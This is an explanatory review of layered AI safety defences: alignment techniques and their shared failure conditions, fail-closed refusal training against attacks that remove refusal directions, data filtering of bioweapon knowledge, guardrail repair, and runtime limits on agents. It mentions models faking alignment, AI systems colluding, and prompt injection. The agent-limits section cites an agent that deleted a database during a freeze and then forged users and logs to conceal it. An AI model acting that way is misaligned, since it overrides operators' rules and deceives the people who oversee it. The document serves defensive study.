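The argument for layers starts from the fact that individual safeguards fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, concludes that developers still cannot fully prevent AI systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for a crime. Safeguards can also fail against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Developers report that its success rate fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but it was still fairly high when attackers had ten attempts.

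If no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers can combine several so that one catches what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this to preventing infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together prevent many infections. Some layers can be outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack.

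Layering has wide support. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes it as developers' response to the limits of individual techniques. Dung and Mai (2025) report in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse.

Dung and Mai also support layers, but they stress that layers add much less protection if they tend to fail together, as many pairs did in the experiments described earlier.

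*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that layers rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted part does not defeat them all. By that standard, a second guard model adds little if it reads the same text as the first, comes from the same model family and is controlled by the same operator.

### Techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for aligning a model, mostly through training. For each one they ask whether it would have a significant chance of failing under seven conditions:

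- Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's cost, including any loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
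- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

The table counts the conditions under which each technique fails.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People compare outputs | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model compares outputs, following written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
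| Debate | Two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker systems, and a stronger system learns from the result | 2 |

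The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they share five failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure conditions but cost the most. Private companies are unlikely to accept that cost because they fear falling behind competitors, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop these two techniques.

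Debate and representation engineering look like the best affordable pair, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both. Debate might expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned, even if representation engineering missed it. Representation engineering would still work if the systems in a debate colluded. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

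Dung and Mai advise researchers to favour techniques that fail differently, often even over more reliable ones. If an existing layer misses 10% of disallowed outputs, adding a layer that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, would cut the share that both miss to 5%. Adding a less reliable layer that misses 20%, independently of the first, would cut it to 2%.

This advice is sound, but the table is a weak basis for choosing particular layers. Its entries are based on argument, not measured failure rates, and two techniques may share a condition without failing on the same occasions. In places, Dung and Mai's discussion is also less favourable than their table. For example, they write that systems trained by iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but the table marks neither as a problem for the technique.

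The comparison also leaves out guardrails and monitoring. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they differ from alignment training. Their argument therefore supports adding a guardrail to an RLHF-trained model, though a guardrail that learned from similar human or AI labels may fail in some of the same cases as the model.

### Putting the judgment inside the model

Ball and colleagues, whose theorem rules out very fast filters that work for every model, doubt that a separate filter can judge what should be blocked. The alternative is to train the model itself to decide whether to answer a request. A model that can decode a disguised request has enough computing power to judge what it decoded, while a small filter might not. Users can also run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) without its filters, but the judgment it was trained to make stays in the model.

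One objection to relying on the model alone is that nothing catches the error if its judgment fails. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found this kind of weakness in ordinary safety training. In four models, removing one direction in the activations (a fixed weighted sum of them, like the one a linear probe computes) stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Six kinds of attack also weakened this direction, by up to 83%.

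They call such a model fail-open, because it complies when part of its safety mechanism fails. To make it fail-closed, so that it still refuses, they repeat three steps ten times:

1. Find a direction that the model currently needs in order to refuse.
2. Remove that direction from the activations, along with all those found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests without any of them.

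The model therefore has to learn a new way to refuse in each round. For most of the models, training also penalises divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. This KL penalty takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one in RLHF, so it becomes very large if the model stops giving answers that the original would have given. That suits this method, which could otherwise teach a model to refuse everything. Without the penalty, Gemma 2 2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless prompts. With the strongest penalty tested, it complied with 94.5%, while the success rate of attacks rose from 0.1% to 1.8%.

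Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the six attacks succeeded on average 28.4% of the time against the original models and 1.6% against the fail-closed versions. The best competing method reached 2.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. But the fail-closed models refused fewer harmless prompts that look harmful, 20.4% compared with 38.8% for that competitor. The original models refused 7.6%.

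One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B defended with this method, although two of the competing methods stopped it completely. Coalson and Hong did not test models trained to reason at length, which may refuse differently. Three of the attacks searched directly for weaknesses in each defended model, but they used standard settings, so nobody tailored an attack to the new design.

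### Is this layering under another name?

In one sense the model itself is layered, because it has several ways to refuse and can still refuse after losing some of them. After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised the rate to 97% in a comparison model, where each round of training removed only the latest direction and so let the model keep relying on earlier ones.

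But the refusal mechanisms are much less separate than a model and an outside monitor. They share weights and learned from the same 5,000 harmful prompts, so a kind of harm missing from those prompts could get past every mechanism. Anyone who can change the weights can attack them all at once.

The directions also weaken together. In Llama 3 8B, only the first five were clearly active on harmful prompts, and every attack that Coalson and Hong describe in detail weakened all five. One attack weakened each direction by 10% to 15%, while two others weakened the first two directions by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%. Enough of the signal usually remained for the model to refuse. This redundancy makes the model a better safety layer, but it doesn't replace a layer outside the model.

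### Changing the reference model

Developers can also change the reference model so that later training has less disallowed output to suppress. In the tilting formula, the disallowed mass after training depends on both the rewards and the reference model's disallowed mass $p$. Developers can try to lower $p$ by filtering the pretraining data so that the model doesn't learn dangerous facts.

A lower $p$ helps even when the reward model is wrong. In the earlier example of a reward model that favoured disallowed output, lowering $p$ from one in 1,000 to one in a million would cut the tuned model's disallowed mass from 96% to 2.2%.

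The benefit is much smaller if a limit on KL divergence is the only protection, because the earlier bound depends on the logarithm of $p$. Under a limit of 1 nat, the same change in $p$ reduces the bound on disallowed mass only from 25% to 12%.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of those terms, about 91% of the total. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

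Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One version of the filtering dropped every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining text, without using the classifier. Another used the classifier in the last stage of training to restore harmless scientific documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four options gave 46% accuracy on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

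The results after further training are more impressive. Earlier methods suppress knowledge in a finished model, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring it back. The filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. This protection quickly stopped working, even when the further training had nothing to do with biology.

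Filtering works well here because dangerous instructions depend on many exact details. Suppose a harmful answer needs 20 separate facts. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time would produce a fully correct answer 12% of the time, while one that guesses each fact from four options would do so about once in a trillion tries. The second model might still write confident but wrong instructions, and if a policy forbids those too, filtering may barely lower $p$.

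These tests used multiple-choice questions and models without instruction training, so they don't measure the disallowed mass of a chatbot. We can reasonably infer that filtering lowers $p$, but nobody has measured by how much for full answers to harmful requests.

### What filtering cannot remove

The probability of disallowed output also depends on the prompt, so a prompt that supplies the missing knowledge can raise it again. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from doing so, but no combination of defences tested withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt.

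O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may give limited extra help if it only repeats what a user found with a search tool. They also suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers and withholding the database from everyone else.

Filtering training data works much better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour, because a model needs no rare facts to write an insult or try to comply with a harmful request. In work that O'Brien and colleagues cite, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. This may be because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than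 for narrow behaviours. It warns that filters make mistakes, particularly across many languages, and that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context.

### Repairing defences as they fail

Another position is that people will get past any defence, so developers should concentrate on responding quickly. This was Vassilev's practical advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers train models against known attacks and attackers look for new ones. Developers can't train against a failure until they have an example of it. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, but attackers still find new ones.

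A guardrail's protection depends heavily on how quickly developers repair it. Suppose that attackers find a new way past it once every 30 days on average, at random times. The guardrail can then be bypassed 6% of the time if developers take two days to fix each flaw, and 49% of the time if they take 20 days. Both figures assume that developers notice every attack as soon as it works, and an unnoticed attack could keep working for much longer.

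Repair suits harms that need repetition, such as fraud or mass harassment, because monitors can spot a pattern of use and the company can close the account. It is much less useful when one answer does lasting damage, because blocking the next request for weapon instructions doesn't take back instructions already delivered. The company also can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

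Each repair can also invalidate earlier tests. For instance, a threshold calibrated on one classifier's scores comes with no guarantee when that classifier is replaced. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends checking the assumptions behind earlier safeguards after every update. Someone also needs the power to act on what monitoring finds. Amer and colleagues want named people and institutions to have the information, time and authority to revise policies or suspend a system. They warn that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight.

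### Limits on what an agent may do

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety for AI agents belongs mainly in the software around the model. This software can require permission for certain actions, run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can affect), record what the agent does, and undo changes.

The best argument from advocates of layers is that training optimises an imperfect measure of what people want, while a permission rule states exactly what an agent may do. In one case they cite, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. A permission rule that blocked database deletions during a freeze would have stopped the agent, whatever it had learned in training.

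Ng and colleagues also want the software to require proof that a task is complete before accepting it. A coding agent's own report of success would not count, and its code would have to pass a fresh run of the tests. They found a check like this documented in only two of the 12 agent systems they examined. At three major conferences, they counted 8 to 12 times as many papers on safety training as on safeguards during use, judging by titles alone.

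Their survey of 52 incidents gives useful examples but doesn't measure how well such controls work. They decided afterwards which control could have prevented each incident, and public reports leave out most cases in which controls succeeded. They also assert that each layer in such a system operates independently, but developers would have to test this.

Action limits suit harms that the operator can define, observe and stop, such as deletions, payments and access to private files. But an agent in a strict sandbox can't do work that requires acting outside it. Asking a person to approve each action is often too slow, and people tend to trust automated systems too much, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

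### Harm done by text alone

An agent can also do harm through actions that look ordinary. Amer and colleagues give the example of a program that only writes a file, but one with harmful contents. If the operator controls the computer that later runs the file, a monitor there can still stop a forbidden action. If the file is a set of instructions for a person, the next action happens outside the system, so the text itself must again be judged.

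Some false text is easier to catch. Ng and colleagues cite a lawyer who filed a brief with six court decisions that a language model had invented. Software could have looked up each decision and rejected the brief without judging its argument. This works because a reliable record of court decisions exists, but no such record could be used to tell whether a message will manipulate its reader.

Someone who reads weapon instructions still has to obtain materials, so society can intervene later by controlling access to them. These controls limit physical actions, and they work whichever model or book the instructions came from. A threat or a defamatory claim does its damage when someone reads it, which leaves no later chance to intervene. A company can vet users before giving them access to sensitive material, but a vetted user can pass the text on.
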